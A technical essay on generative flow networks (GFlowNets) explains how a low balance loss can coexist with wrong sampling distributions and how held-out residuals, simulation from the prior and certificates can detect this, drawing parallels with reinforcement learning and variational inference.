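Z_θ can show that a sampler has collapsed. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia and colleagues) uses the learned value to estimate how much reward a network covers. If a sampler has collapsed onto some of the objects and has a residual of zero on every trajectory leading to them, Z_θ is the total reward of those objects and the TV is 1 − Z_θ/Z. Z is unknown, but it can't be smaller than the total reward of any list of distinct objects. For example, someone who knows about A, B and C can add their rewards to get 3, which proves that a Z_θ of 2 is too low.

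Training P_B along with the rest of the sampler can also lower the loss without making the sampler more accurate. In the toy network with three pairs of causes, P_B gave each building order half of the reward. If P_B instead matched the proportions in which the network uses the two orders, the loss would fall from 0.033 to 0.015, but the network would still produce the three pairs with the same wrong probabilities. This fall is harmless as long as nobody mistakes it for progress, because the theory allows any P_B and the remaining residual reflects only errors in the probabilities of the finished objects.

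Other adjustments to P_B hide a real error. Suppose a hypothesis has a reward of 1 and two building orders, and Z_θ is correct. The network gives the first order a weight of 0.5 and almost never uses the second. If P_B assigns 90% of the reward to the first order, the residual for that order is −0.59, which correctly indicates that something is missing. Training can remove this residual by lowering the 90% to 50%. P_B then assigns the other half of the reward to the second order, which hardly ever appears in the training data, and the network still produces the hypothesis half as often as it should. To detect this, the user can take a known object, draw its building order from P_B rather than the network, and compute the residual on that trajectory.

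Fixing P_B in advance prevents both adjustments but isn't always practical. *Discovery of Diverse and Realistic Financial Tail-Risk Using Generative Flow Networks* (2026) trains P_B jointly because continuous spaces have no natural equivalent of the usual uniform rule.

Detailed balance has many more adjustable quantities, since it learns a flow F(s) for every partial object. Suppose a 20-step trajectory has a total residual of 2, all of it at the last step, where the reward enters. The mean squared residual per step is 4/20, or 0.2. Training can spread the error evenly, at 0.1 per step, by changing only the intermediate flows, which lowers the mean squared residual to 0.01. The intermediate flows cancel in the sum, so the total is still 2, and adding up the residuals along each trajectory reveals the error.

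### Memorising a finite buffer

Many training runs store old trajectories in a replay buffer and train on them again. The financial study calls such a buffer "a standard component in GFlowNet training". Reusing trajectories weakens the argument that a GFlowNet always sees new data and so has little to memorise.

A flexible network can fit every trajectory in its buffer and still be wrong on all the others. Suppose the buffer contains only A and B, and Z_θ is 4. The network could give A and B the correct probability of 0.25 each, C a probability of 0.5, and D none. The buffer loss would be zero, but the TV would be 0.25. Sampling new trajectories from the network would reveal the error, because half of them would end in C with a residual of 0.69, making the on-policy loss 0.24.

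This comparison stops working if Z_θ can fall to 2. The network can then put all its probability on A and B, and new trajectories will have as low a loss as the stored ones. A higher loss on new trajectories suggests memorisation, but similar losses don't rule out collapse.

How a training run selects from its replay buffer also affects what the loss measures. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) propose filling part of each replay batch with the highest-reward objects seen so far. They also report that a key difficulty in training is underfitting, in which networks produce low-reward objects too often. A loss averaged over such a batch gives little weight to these low-reward objects.

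There is little direct evidence that GFlowNets memorise their buffers. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) found in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* that GFlowNets are sensitive to offline training, which uses a fixed collection of trajectories, and to training on trajectories from another policy. This shows that the source of the data matters, but a network can do badly offline without memorising anything if the data miss important regions.

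### Choosing checkpoints and settings by the same loss

People often save a network at many points during training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest measured loss. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true expected loss of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 0.031. This is the simplest form of the regressional Goodhart effect. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new trajectories from the same μ removes this bias.

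Choosing between training settings by their loss is riskier, because the settings can change μ. The collapsed four-hypothesis sampler scores 0.0002 on its own trajectories and 9.5 if 10% of the choices are random. Someone comparing training losses across exploration rates would therefore tend to prefer the run with the least exploration. Repeating the measurement wouldn't remove this bias if each run still used its own μ. A ranking that changes when all the candidates are evaluated on the same trajectories is a warning sign of the bias.

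*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when this kind of selection does harm, rather than merely making the measure optimistic. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and long tails make a Goodhart effect more likely. The proof is not about balance losses, but a trajectory with a squared residual of 191 that almost never enters the average looks much more like the long-tailed case than like ordinary measurement noise.

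The simplest protection is to fix the training budget beforehand and report whatever network it produces. Dall'Antonia and colleagues did this in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, where they ran four random seeds per method and did not select a best checkpoint. This prevents bias from selecting among checkpoints, but choosing the settings can still introduce the same bias.

### A defence of using the residual twice

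A good reply to these worries is that a balance residual of zero on every trajectory guarantees correct sampling. Most proxies don't guarantee the goal, even at their best value. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, when no height guarantees that somebody can play. But if somebody solves an equation by minimising the difference between its two sides, and the difference reaches zero, the solution is correct however they found it and needs no further test.

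The theorem of Whitammer and colleagues supports this reply. It holds however the parameters arose, so it applies equally to a network trained on the residual and to one picked from a thousand checkpoints. If the residual is zero everywhere, Z_θ must equal Z, and P_B can't hide an error in an unused building order because the residual is zero there too. With only six trajectories, somebody could check them all and prove that the sampler is faithful, even if the network had also been trained on the residual.

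However, the reply requires the residual to be exactly zero on every trajectory. The original four-hypothesis sampler fails the first requirement, because its on-policy loss is 0.0002, and its TV is 0.5. If the sampler gave C and D a probability of exactly zero, its on-policy loss would be exactly zero, but its TV would still be 0.5. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues analyse this second situation, in which a network has collapsed onto a subset of the objects and satisfies the balance condition on every trajectory that leads to that subset. On-policy training with the standard loss could not then correct the collapse.

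Real training runs meet neither requirement. The reply also assumes that zero loss corresponds to the right distribution, which is not true of every modified objective.

Part of the defence holds in a weaker form. Training on the residual weakens it only a little as evidence if the user fixes a broad μ in advance, can bound the coverage ratio, and computes the final loss on new trajectories from that μ. For the four hypotheses, uniformly random choices give a coverage ratio of exactly 1 and a loss of 95, which is too high to mistake for success. On a large problem, uniformly random choices can leave the ratio enormous. The user would then need a μ that is broad but still reaches the objects that matter, and finding one may be nearly as hard as building the sampler.

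## Experiments in which a good training score went with wrong samples

The theorem about zero loss applies to the standard balance losses. Researchers often modify a loss to speed up training, and a small modification can change which distribution the sampler draws from when the loss is zero. This happened with two published variants of detailed balance.

### A loss of zero with a free factor in it

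An ordinary GFlowNet receives reward information only at the last step of a trajectory. Forward-looking (FL) GFlowNets, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, provide some of it earlier. The designer gives every partial object s an energy E(s), which is zero for the empty object and satisfies e^(−E(x)) = R(x) for a finished object x. The flow is then F(s) = e^(−E(s)) F̃(s), and the network learns only the correction F̃. LED GFlowNets (for "learning energy decompositions"), which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024, work the same way but learn the energy differences with a second network.

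With this substitution, detailed balance for a single step from s to s′ becomes

e^(−E(s)) F̃(s) P_F(s′|s) = e^(−E(s′)) F̃(s′) P_B(s|s′).

If the loss is zero, this equation holds at every step. Multiplying the equations along a trajectory from the empty object s₀ to x cancels everything in between and leaves

F̃(s₀) P_F(τ) = R(x) F̃(x) P_B(τ|x).

Adding this up over all trajectories that end in x removes P_B, because its values sum to 1. The network therefore produces x with probability R(x) F̃(x)/F̃(s₀). This is the target distribution if F̃(x) is the same for every finished object. Hu and colleagues note that the correct version of the method fixes F̃(x) at 1. If the code lets the network learn F̃(x), the loss can be zero for any positive values of F̃(x), so the sampler can be wrong by any factor.

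This omission is easy to miss in an FL GFlowNet because the reward also enters through the energies, so the network still tends to favour high-reward objects. In ordinary detailed balance, the reward enters only when the code sets F(x) to R(x). Without that step, the loss would not depend on the reward at all, and the samples would soon look wrong.

If F̃(x) happens to equal R(x) in the earlier example of three pairs of causes with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the sampling probabilities are proportional to 36, 9 and 1. They are then 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the TV is 0.18 even though the loss is zero.

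### The score that rated the faulty samplers perfect

In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues trained FL and LED GFlowNets without fixing the terminal flow and compared them with a standard trajectory-balance network on three tasks. The first was to build sets of 16 elements chosen from 32, and the second was to build bags of 8 items of 16 kinds, with repeats allowed. The third was to generate DNA sequences of length 10, with a reward that came from laboratory measurements of how strongly each sequence binds to the yeast protein PHO4. They didn't run FL on the third task because partial sequences had no obvious energy.

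Each sampler's score was a popular accuracy measure, the average reward of its samples divided by the average reward under the target distribution, capped at 100%.

| Task | LED, terminal flow free | FL, terminal flow free | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.74 |
| Bags | 100.00 | 100.00 | 81.38 |
| PHO4 | 100.00 | not run | 96.98 |

The trajectory-balance network had the worst training loss of the three but was the only one that learned the target well, as measured by FCS, a metric that compares relative probabilities within small batches of objects. The two faulty samplers also did better on two other common indicators, the number of high-reward objects found during training and the average reward of the best 100.

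The cap explains the perfect scores. In the example with three pairs, the average reward is 4.6 under the target and 5.3 for the faulty sampler. The ratio is 115%, which the cap reduces to 100%. A sampler that always returned ab would also score 100%, while the half-trained network from earlier, with a TV of only 0.06, would score 95%.

Because the objective had changed, and the published comparison covers scores and samples but not each run's final loss, these results don't show that a low standard balance loss is misleading. In the three-pair example, the standard trajectory residual would have revealed the error. Its mean square on the faulty sampler's own trajectories is 0.13, even with the best possible Z_θ, while the modified loss is zero. The case is a reason to check which loss approached zero, including how the code treats finished objects.

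Experienced researchers made this mistake. Da Silva and colleagues repeated their experiments with Pan and colleagues' public code and got similar results. LED's main author confirmed by email that his code for the set task, adapted from Pan's, did not fix the terminal flow, but said that his other experiments were correct. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected if many different distributions minimise the loss, and this symptom was visible without any special metric.

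### Wrong inputs to a correct formula

A balance loss can also reach zero for the wrong distribution if the formula is right but the code gives it the wrong probabilities. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) analyses a common way this happens when building graphs such as molecules. Suppose a partial molecule has two interchangeable atoms. Attaching a new atom to either one gives the same molecule, so the probability of that step is the sum of the probabilities of the two actions. Detecting such duplicates at every step takes a lot of computation, and many implementations use only the probability of the action taken.

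Kim and colleagues prove that, when a network builds a graph node by node, the ratio of duplicate forward actions to duplicate backward actions at each step equals the ratio of the graph's number of symmetries before the step to its number after. The intermediate symmetry counts cancel along a trajectory. If the code ignores duplicates in both directions, a sampler trained to zero loss therefore draws each graph with probability proportional to its reward divided by its number of symmetries. Relative to a molecule with only the trivial symmetry, which leaves everything in place, a molecule with four symmetries comes up a quarter as often as it should. In ZINC250k, a standard collection of molecules, 18% have at least four. Multiplying the reward by the number of symmetries before training corrects the error.

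This error is harder to detect than a free terminal flow, because the standard residual would still be zero on new trajectories if the same code supplied the probabilities.

The reward can also be wrong. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita, 2024) updates a sampler as data arrive, using the previous network in place of the old posterior to avoid revisiting old data. The paper's proof that zero loss gives the right posterior assumes that the previous network was correct. If it wasn't, the new network can reach zero loss and still inherit the old errors, although the paper's analysis suggests that these matter little when the new batch of data is large.

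### Training that levels off short of the target

The accuracy measure comes from *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, which used it to study underfitting. The average reward then approaches the target average from below, so a capped score is reasonable in that case. The paper also warned that a sampler can match the average reward while giving every object the wrong probability.

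In tests on five tasks small enough to compute the target average exactly, a network trained with trajectory balance reached that average on three. On a fourth, SIX6, the task was to generate DNA strings of length 8. The network drew 800,000 samples over 50,000 training rounds, more than 12 for each of the 65,536 possible strings, and levelled off at 98.0% of the target average. On PHO4, which has about a million possible strings, it levelled off at 78.3%.

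On SIX6, a combination of the paper's proposed changes reached the full target average in about 4,600 rounds. It used a way of representing the policy that the paper describes as no more expressive than the usual one, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why the baseline settled on a worse solution. The same combination did worse than the baseline on PHO4, at 73%, so it doesn't always help.

The evidence is limited to plateaus in average reward, which the paper doesn't relate to values of the balance loss. The percentages are also specific to 2023 training recipes. Later, da Silva and colleagues reported 97% for trajectory balance on PHO4, so the shortfall presumably depends a good deal on how the network is trained. But the practical problem remains, because people usually stop training when progress stops, and on a large problem they don't know the target average, so they can't tell that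 the average reward has levelled off too low.

A sampler can also collect high rewards but produce the high-reward samples in the wrong proportions. In *f-Trajectory Balance*, researchers tuned a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, to produce only even or only odd handwritten digits. An existing balance-type loss, relative trajectory balance, produced digits of the right parity, but too many zeros when the target was even digits. The paper's explanation is that zeros are easier to distinguish from odd digits than the other even digits are.

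### A parallel from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a longer record of training on a consistency condition. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, which in a deterministic environment is

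Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The Bellman error is the left side minus the right. Like the detailed-balance residual, it compares two neighbouring estimates from the same network, and it is zero everywhere only if all the estimates are correct.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well it stands in for the value error Δ, the difference between the estimated and true values. The two are related by

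Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ Δ(s′, a′).

Errors of the same sign at successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. An equally accurate one that is too high or too low by 1 at random in each state has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1.

Detailed balance has the same weakness. If both policies are correct and e(s) is the error in the learned log F(s), the residual for a step is e(s) − e(s′). An error shared by all the intermediate flows therefore cancels at every step except the last, where the loss compares the flow with the reward. In the FL and LED variants with free terminal flows, the shared error could cancel at the last step too.

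The experiments used five simulated robots and the policy of a fully trained agent. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) trains directly on the squared Bellman error. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) fits the left side of the Bellman equation to a right side computed with a frozen copy of the network, which it updates periodically. The training data came either from the policy itself or from increasingly noisy versions of it. The table shows the results for two of the robots, with value error given as a fraction of the average true value. "Noisy" means the highest noise level.

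| Robot and data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, policy's own | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, policy's own | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

On the noisy Humanoid data, BRM had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than FQE's but a value error six times larger. BRM's Bellman error was far lower on the noisy data than on the policy's own data, but its value error was ten times higher. Fujimoto and colleagues computed these figures on separate test data collected in the same way as the training data, so memorising the training set can't explain the low Bellman errors.

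They attribute the mismatch to transitions missing from the data. Suppose the data contain a single step, from s₀ to s₁, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. A network can output any number C for Q at s₀ and C/γ for Q at s₁. The Bellman error on the data is then zero, but the value error at s₀ is C. Only a transition out of s₁ could reveal the mistake.

This result is only an analogy, because it comes from reinforcement learning rather than from measurements on samplers. In reinforcement learning the values are the intended output, whereas a GFlowNet with wrong intermediate flows can still sample correctly if its forward policy is right. The result is still relevant to samplers because it shows that a network trained directly on a consistency condition can satisfy it very well on the available data and be less accurate than one that satisfies it badly.

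### A parallel from variational inference

Variational inference fits an approximation, often a normal distribution, to the posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO equals log Z minus the KL divergence of the approximation from the posterior. The best possible ELBO is usually unknown, so users tend to watch for the ELBO curve to flatten.

In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) tested this practice with a diagnostic called k̂. It computes the ratio of the posterior's density to the approximation's at draws from the approximation, then estimates how heavily a few extreme ratios dominate. They treat values above 0.7 as a sign that the approximation is unreliable. In a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations, the software's recommended rule stopped the optimiser when the relative change in the ELBO, the training objective,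 fell below 0.01. The curve already looked flat by then, but k̂ was 4.4. Tightening the threshold to 0.00001 brought k̂ down to 0.61, below the 0.7 cutoff.

Further optimisation doesn't always help. For a small model of eight schools, k̂ was 1.00 because a normal distribution could not match the funnel shape of the posterior. Rewriting the model in different variables reduced k̂ to 0.64. For a cancer classifier with 7,129 features and 72 patients, k̂ was 9.8.

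Yao and colleagues also describe a failure that their diagnostic misses. If the posterior has two well-separated peaks holding 80% and 20% of the probability, and the approximation fits only the larger, the ratio is the same at every draw and k̂ indicates no problem. A balance residual measured on the same draws could also fail to detect the missing peak, as it did with the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler.

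More recent software still has problems of this kind. Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, tested three popular packages on about the easiest problem possible, a one-dimensional normal posterior that the approximation can match exactly. With its default settings, PyMC returned a standard deviation that was wrong by about 5%, and the bias persisted for millions of iterations. An error of that size lowers the ELBO by only about 0.0025, which is hard to see on a noisy curve. The error is also small in TV, at about 0.02, so the result matters mainly because the problem was so easy.

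### Where the loss did track the error

However, in some of the same experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error and the value error were strongly correlated when they looked at one algorithm at a time and measured both errors on the policy's own transitions. They suggest that value functions trained by the same algorithm tend to be biased in similar ways. A low Bellman error also limits the value error in theory, because the average value error on those transitions is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average absolute Bellman error. BRM's value error on this data was no more than 0.16 on any of the five robots.

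The variational results are similar. In the regression example, continuing to optimise the same ELBO for the same model reduced k̂ from 4.4 to 0.61. In PyMC, Andersen and colleagues removed the bias by changing the optimiser or by using more random draws to estimate each update. In both cases, better optimisation of the same objective improved the answer, and the approximation was flexible enough to represent a good one.

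The correlation in reinforcement learning should be applied to GFlowNets with care, because "on-policy" means something different in the two settings. In reinforcement learning, the policy under evaluation is fixed, and its own transitions are exactly the ones that matter, however wrong the value function is. A GFlowNet's on-policy trajectories, however, come from the sampler whose errors are in question. A closer equivalent would be to draw finished objects from the target distribution and use P_B to sample the order in which each was built, but this normally isn't possible.

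In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues trained GFlowNets on an artificial two-ring target and examined the trajectory-balance residual on each ring separately. The separate residuals showed that their training method didn't fit one region well at the expense of the rest, as ordinary random exploration can. They could make this comparison because they had designed the target and knew where both rings were.

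## Measuring the residual on held-out trajectories

Most users don't know their target well enough to check each region separately, but they can measure the residual on held-out trajectories, ones that weren't used to train the sampler or choose among its versions. What this measurement can reveal depends mostly on where the trajectories come from.

### The order of the steps

A tester who makes choices after seeing the results can easily make a bad sampler look good. Doing things in this order prevents most of that:

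1. Freeze the checkpoint, including Z_θ and P_B. Refitting Z_θ to the test trajectories would be a form of training, and for the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler a change in Z_θ alone cut the on-policy loss by a factor of about 2,500.
2. Fix a threshold c for |h|, and decide how many trajectories may exceed it. Both numbers should follow from the sampling error that the application can tolerate.
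3. Choose the sources of the test trajectories and the number to draw from each.
4. Compute h once for every trajectory, without updating the network.
5. Report the tail as well as the mean. For each source separately, this means the mean of h², the largest |h|, the share of trajectories above c, and the finished objects with the worst residuals.

Reporting residuals separately for each source matters because a source with many trajectories can hide large residuals from a source with few. If a tester pools 1,000 trajectories from the collapsed sampler with ten from the target, about five of the 1,010, or 0.5%, will have a residual of −13.8, but the 99th percentile of |h| will still be almost zero.

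### What to hold out

Although a GFlowNet has no fixed dataset to split, the tester can still withhold several kinds of thing.

The simplest held-out set is a random selection of finished objects. This is a weak test, because a network that has trained on an object's near neighbours may need to generalise very little. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio used a harder test. Their objects were graphs of up to seven nodes, and they withheld randomly chosen graphs of at least six nodes, along with every graph the network could build from them.

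Withholding a whole region is harder still. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, skipped the loss on every trajectory that passed through a hidden part of a grid. However, the final sampler would be better if it had trained on the withheld region. A sensible compromise is to withhold the region only in a trial run, but the result then applies to the training method and not to the network people will use.

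If the network takes a query or a dataset as input, the tester can withhold some queries or datasets from training. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trains an image generator on 60 object categories and tests it on 20 others. For a network that samples hypotheses given data, the tester would withhold whole datasets.

The tester can also draw the test trajectories by a method that training never used, which matters most for coverage.

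### Why fresh draws from the sampler are not enough

Fresh draws from the sampler can show that a network has memorised its replay buffer, but they are a poor test of coverage. The collapsed four-hypothesis sampler produces one of its two missing hypotheses about once in a million runs, so a test on 1,000 fresh draws would miss the fault with probability 0.999. Those two hypotheses hold half of the target's probability, so a test on ten draws from the target would detect the fault with the same probability.

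Researchers have run into the same problem with other neural samplers. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) cites a benchmarking study's conclusion that tests restricted to the model's own support are the wrong way to detect mode collapse, and another study in which samplers collapsed while their training objectives looked good.

There is one exception. If somebody knows the true Z and sets Z_θ to it, the sampler's own trajectories do carry information about what is missing. A step in a proof by Krichel and colleagues gives

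TV ≤ (on-policy mean of h²)^(1/4) / √2.

When Z_θ is set to its true value of 4, the collapsed sampler has an on-policy loss of 0.48. This puts an upper limit of 0.59 on the TV, which is actually 0.5. The sampler gives A and B twice their proper probability, which the loss would not have revealed if Z_θ were 2. Because the limit depends on the fourth root of the loss, the loss must be below 0.0004 to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1.

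### How to get draws from the target

To produce a target-side trajectory, the tester draws a finished object x from the target, then draws a building order for x from the backward policy. Only the first step is hard, but a test needs perhaps a thousand draws instead of millions, they can be slow to produce, and some of them can come from problems other than the one of interest.

On a small enough problem, the tester can list every object, compute Z and draw from the target exactly. Atanackovic and Bengio's graph environment has 72,296 states, and computing the learned distribution over all of them took about ten seconds on a GPU. Enumeration also gives the total variation distance directly, so the tester doesn't need the residual as evidence there. The small problem can still show how the residual relates to the error, but that relation may not hold on the full problem.

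Long Markov chains work on larger problems, but they can get stuck. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) explains why the usual checks can miss this. A common check compares several chains, but if they all start near the same mode, they will agree with each other and never reach the other modes. Starting the chains from the GFlowNet's own samples risks this failure, so starting points from another source are safer.

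Planted solutions are objects that the tester knows should come up. The tester may have built the problem around them or may know them from earlier work, such as molecules already known to bind to the protein in question. A large negative residual on one of them means that the network gives that trajectory too little weight. *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) proposes a more systematic version, with synthetic targets that vary in dimension and in the distance between their modes. It focuses on whether a sampler recovers the relative weights of the modes, which is harder than finding them. A planted solution shows whether the sampler has lost that object, but a handful of them gives little information about the total probability it has lost, because they aren't a random sample from the target.

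### Simulation gives exact posterior draws

In Bayesian problems there is a way to get exact target-side draws at almost no cost. The tester draws a hypothesis from the prior and then simulates data from that hypothesis. That hypothesis is an exact draw from the posterior for those data. Grosse and colleagues justify this with an identity:

p(data) × p(hypothesis | data) = p(hypothesis) × p(data | hypothesis).

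The right side describes what the tester did, and the left side describes someone who received the data first and then sampled the posterior perfectly. The two procedures produce any given pair of hypothesis and data with the same probability. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) had already used this fact to get exact posterior samples for simulated data.

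For the broken machine, the tester would draw a pair of faulty parts from the prior, simulate the symptoms they cause, and give those symptoms to the network. The residual on an order of building that pair is then a target-side residual. The reward is still the prior times the likelihood, so the tester can compute every term in the formula.

Each simulated dataset supplies only one exact draw from the target, so 1,000 such draws require 1,000 datasets. This needs little compute if the network takes the dataset as input. If the network was trained for a single dataset, each simulated dataset needs its own training run, and the test then evaluates the training method.

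The larger difficulty is that the user cares about the real data, and simulated datasets can look nothing like it when the priors are broad. Grosse and colleagues suggest first estimating the model's hyperparameters (settings such as the noise level) from the real data and simulating from those. They then run the sampling algorithm on both datasets and check that its progress looks similar. For a regression model, the curves on real and simulated data levelled off at about the same rate. Grosse and colleagues call this comparison heuristic and say they would prefer a stronger one. Simulated data also can't reveal that the model itself is wrong, since the model generated them.

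Simulation has caught errors in practice. Grosse and colleagues found a bug in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, while testing their method. *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (2025) reports a test that simulates parameters in two ways, one of which uses a proposed MCMC algorithm. The two sets of draws should have matched but did not, so the algorithm was sampling from the wrong distribution. Rank and coverage tests, which the next section describes, also use simulation.

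### A certificate from two sets of draws

Lei and colleagues turn held-out residuals into a limit on the sampling error. The tester draws m independent trajectories from the target side and n from the sampler. If |h| ≤ c on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

TV ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

With c = 0.05, 1,000 draws from each side and 95% confidence (α = 0.025), the first term is 0.105 and the other two are 0.0037 each. The TV is therefore at most about 0.113. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible objects, so the same 2,000 trajectories would be enough for a space of any size.

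The proof is short and correct. A trajectory is bad if the absolute value of its residual exceeds c. Let ε be the probability that a target-side draw is bad, and η the probability that a draw from the sampler is bad.

- If ε were larger than log(1/α)/m, the chance of seeing no bad trajectory in m draws would be below α. The same reasoning limits η.
- On good trajectories, the residual allows the sampler's weight to be too high by a factor of at most e^c. Z_θ can be too low by a factor of at most e^c/(1 − ε), because the good trajectories alone account for a share 1 − ε of the target. The sampler's probability is therefore at most e^(2c)/(1 − ε) times the target's.
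- Adding up the sampler's excess over all good trajectories gives at most e^(2c) − 1 + ε. The bad ones add at most η.

The sum limits the TV between trajectories, and the TV between finished objects can't be larger.

As with the worst-case bound, the first term is looser than it has to be. If the tester discards the bad trajectories and rescales each distribution, the two distributions differ by at most (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1), which is 0.025 when c is 0.05. Discarding changes the target by ε and the sampler by η, which together add 0.0074, so the total is at most about 0.032. This limit uses the same measurements as the published one and is less than a third as large.

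A single residual above c breaks the premise of the theorem. The tester could raise c to cover that trajectory, but once c reaches about 0.35, the published limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative. It is better to keep c and allow a larger ε. If one target-side draw in 1,000 is bad, the exact binomial limit on ε at the same confidence rises from 0.0037 to 0.0056, and the limit on the TV rises only from 0.113 to 0.114.

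That small change is correct for the TV, but it can be misleading. If the one bad residual is −13.8, the sampler has practically lost that hypothesis, and a user who cares about it should not be reassured by 0.114. Even after 1,000 clean draws, up to 0.37% of the target's probability could still lie on trajectories the sampler almost never produces. For a 95% chance of catching a lost hypothesis with target probability p, a user needs about 3/p target-side draws. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million would need about three million, so it is better to plant it and test it directly.

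If each target-side draw comes from a different simulated dataset, the same proof bounds the average TV over such datasets. An average of 0.113 would still allow a TV above 0.5 on about a fifth of them, and the real dataset could be similar to those.

### What the same draws say about the KL divergence

Subtracting the average h over target-side draws from the average h over sampler draws also gives an estimate that needs no threshold. The constant that depends on Z_θ cancels, so the expected difference is the symmetric KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories.

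For the collapsed sampler, the averages are about 0 and −6.9, and their difference of 6.9 is the true symmetric KL. For the toy network with three pairs of causes, the difference is 0.032, while the true value for the finished pairs is 0.015, because the difference also includes errors in the building order. Using this difference avoids the coverage ratio in the bound of Hu and colleagues, since the trajectories come from the two distributions that the divergence compares. It is still only an estimate, and a rare trajectory with an enormous residual can be missing from both samples.

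Grosse and colleagues derived the same kind of two-sided bound for annealed importance sampling, a method that moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to the target. They checked it on 7-by-7 grids, where they could compute the true divergence. On the two hard targets, which had separated modes, the bound was too high by 9% and 26%. On an easy target, the bound was more than ten times the true divergence, but both were small (0.07 and 0.005), so the bound still correctly indicated a good sampler.

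### When the target draws come from a list of known objects

Lei and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from the full target is often impossible. They instead choose a subset of objects, draw target-side trajectories from those objects in proportion to reward, and use only sampler trajectories that end in the subset. The certificate then covers the relative probabilities within the subset. In training, the subset is a buffer of the highest-reward objects found so far. For RNA sequences of length 14, the buffer held 10,000 of about 268 million possible sequences.

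This certificate can't detect objects that nobody has found. If the buffer for the four-hypothesis problem contained only A and B, every residual would be close to zero and the sampler would pass. The result would be true for A and B, because the sampler does produce them in the right proportions. Lei and colleagues say that the restricted result extends to the whole space if the subset contains nearly all of the reward and Z_θ matches the subset's total. The collapsed sampler meets the second condition exactly, with a Z_θ of 2, but it fails the first, and somebody who knew only A and B could not tell.

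The restricted version can still be useful for monitoring. On the RNA task, an ordinary estimate of the distance from the target stopped improving even with 100,000 samples, while the bounds still showed progress with 1,000. Lei and colleagues expect a modest buffer to capture most of the reward in typical applications. This is plausible when a few objects account for most of the reward, but least plausible when a posterior is spread over many hypotheses, where a faithful sampler is most valuable.

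### How well GFlowNets do on trajectories they never saw

A held-out test would matter less if GFlowNets reliably generalised from the trajectories they had seen. There is some evidence that they do under favourable conditions.

In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva and colleagues give the first useful statistical guarantees for unseen trajectories. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected error on new data by the error on the observed data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the final distribution over network parameters and a reference distribution chosen without those data. They drew 30,000 trajectories, learned the reference on 60% of them, and evaluated the bound on the other 12,000. With that many trajectories and 95% confidence, the penalty is at most 0.02 if the final distribution equals the reference, and about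 0.2 if the divergence is 1,000. The bounds were informative on all four tasks: sets, bags, sequences and the DNA task SIX6.

Those guarantees have three limits. They cover the small-batch metric FCS but not the balance loss, because the standard theory requires a bounded loss and a squared log-residual has no upper bound. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution over networks, not to a single checkpoint. Most importantly, they assume independent trajectories from one fixed distribution and ensure accuracy only on further trajectories from it. Krichel and colleagues prove a bound for the balance loss under a similar assumption, which they call unrealistic because a GFlowNet normally learns from its own changing policy. Companion results by da Silva and colleagues suggest that guarantees get harder to obtain as trajectories get longer.

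The controlled studies hide part of a small problem and compute the learned distribution exactly. Krichel and colleagues hid up to 675 randomly chosen states on a 30-by-30 grid. Networks trained with detailed balance reconstructed the hidden parts slightly better than those trained with trajectory balance. In a harder test, they stopped the network from finishing any object beyond a certain length during training. With a limit of 7, the network put the unseen modes in the right places, but in another run with a limit of 12, it did worse on the states furthest from those it had trained on. Success on hidden states surrounded by visible ones is therefore weak evidence of success in distant regions.

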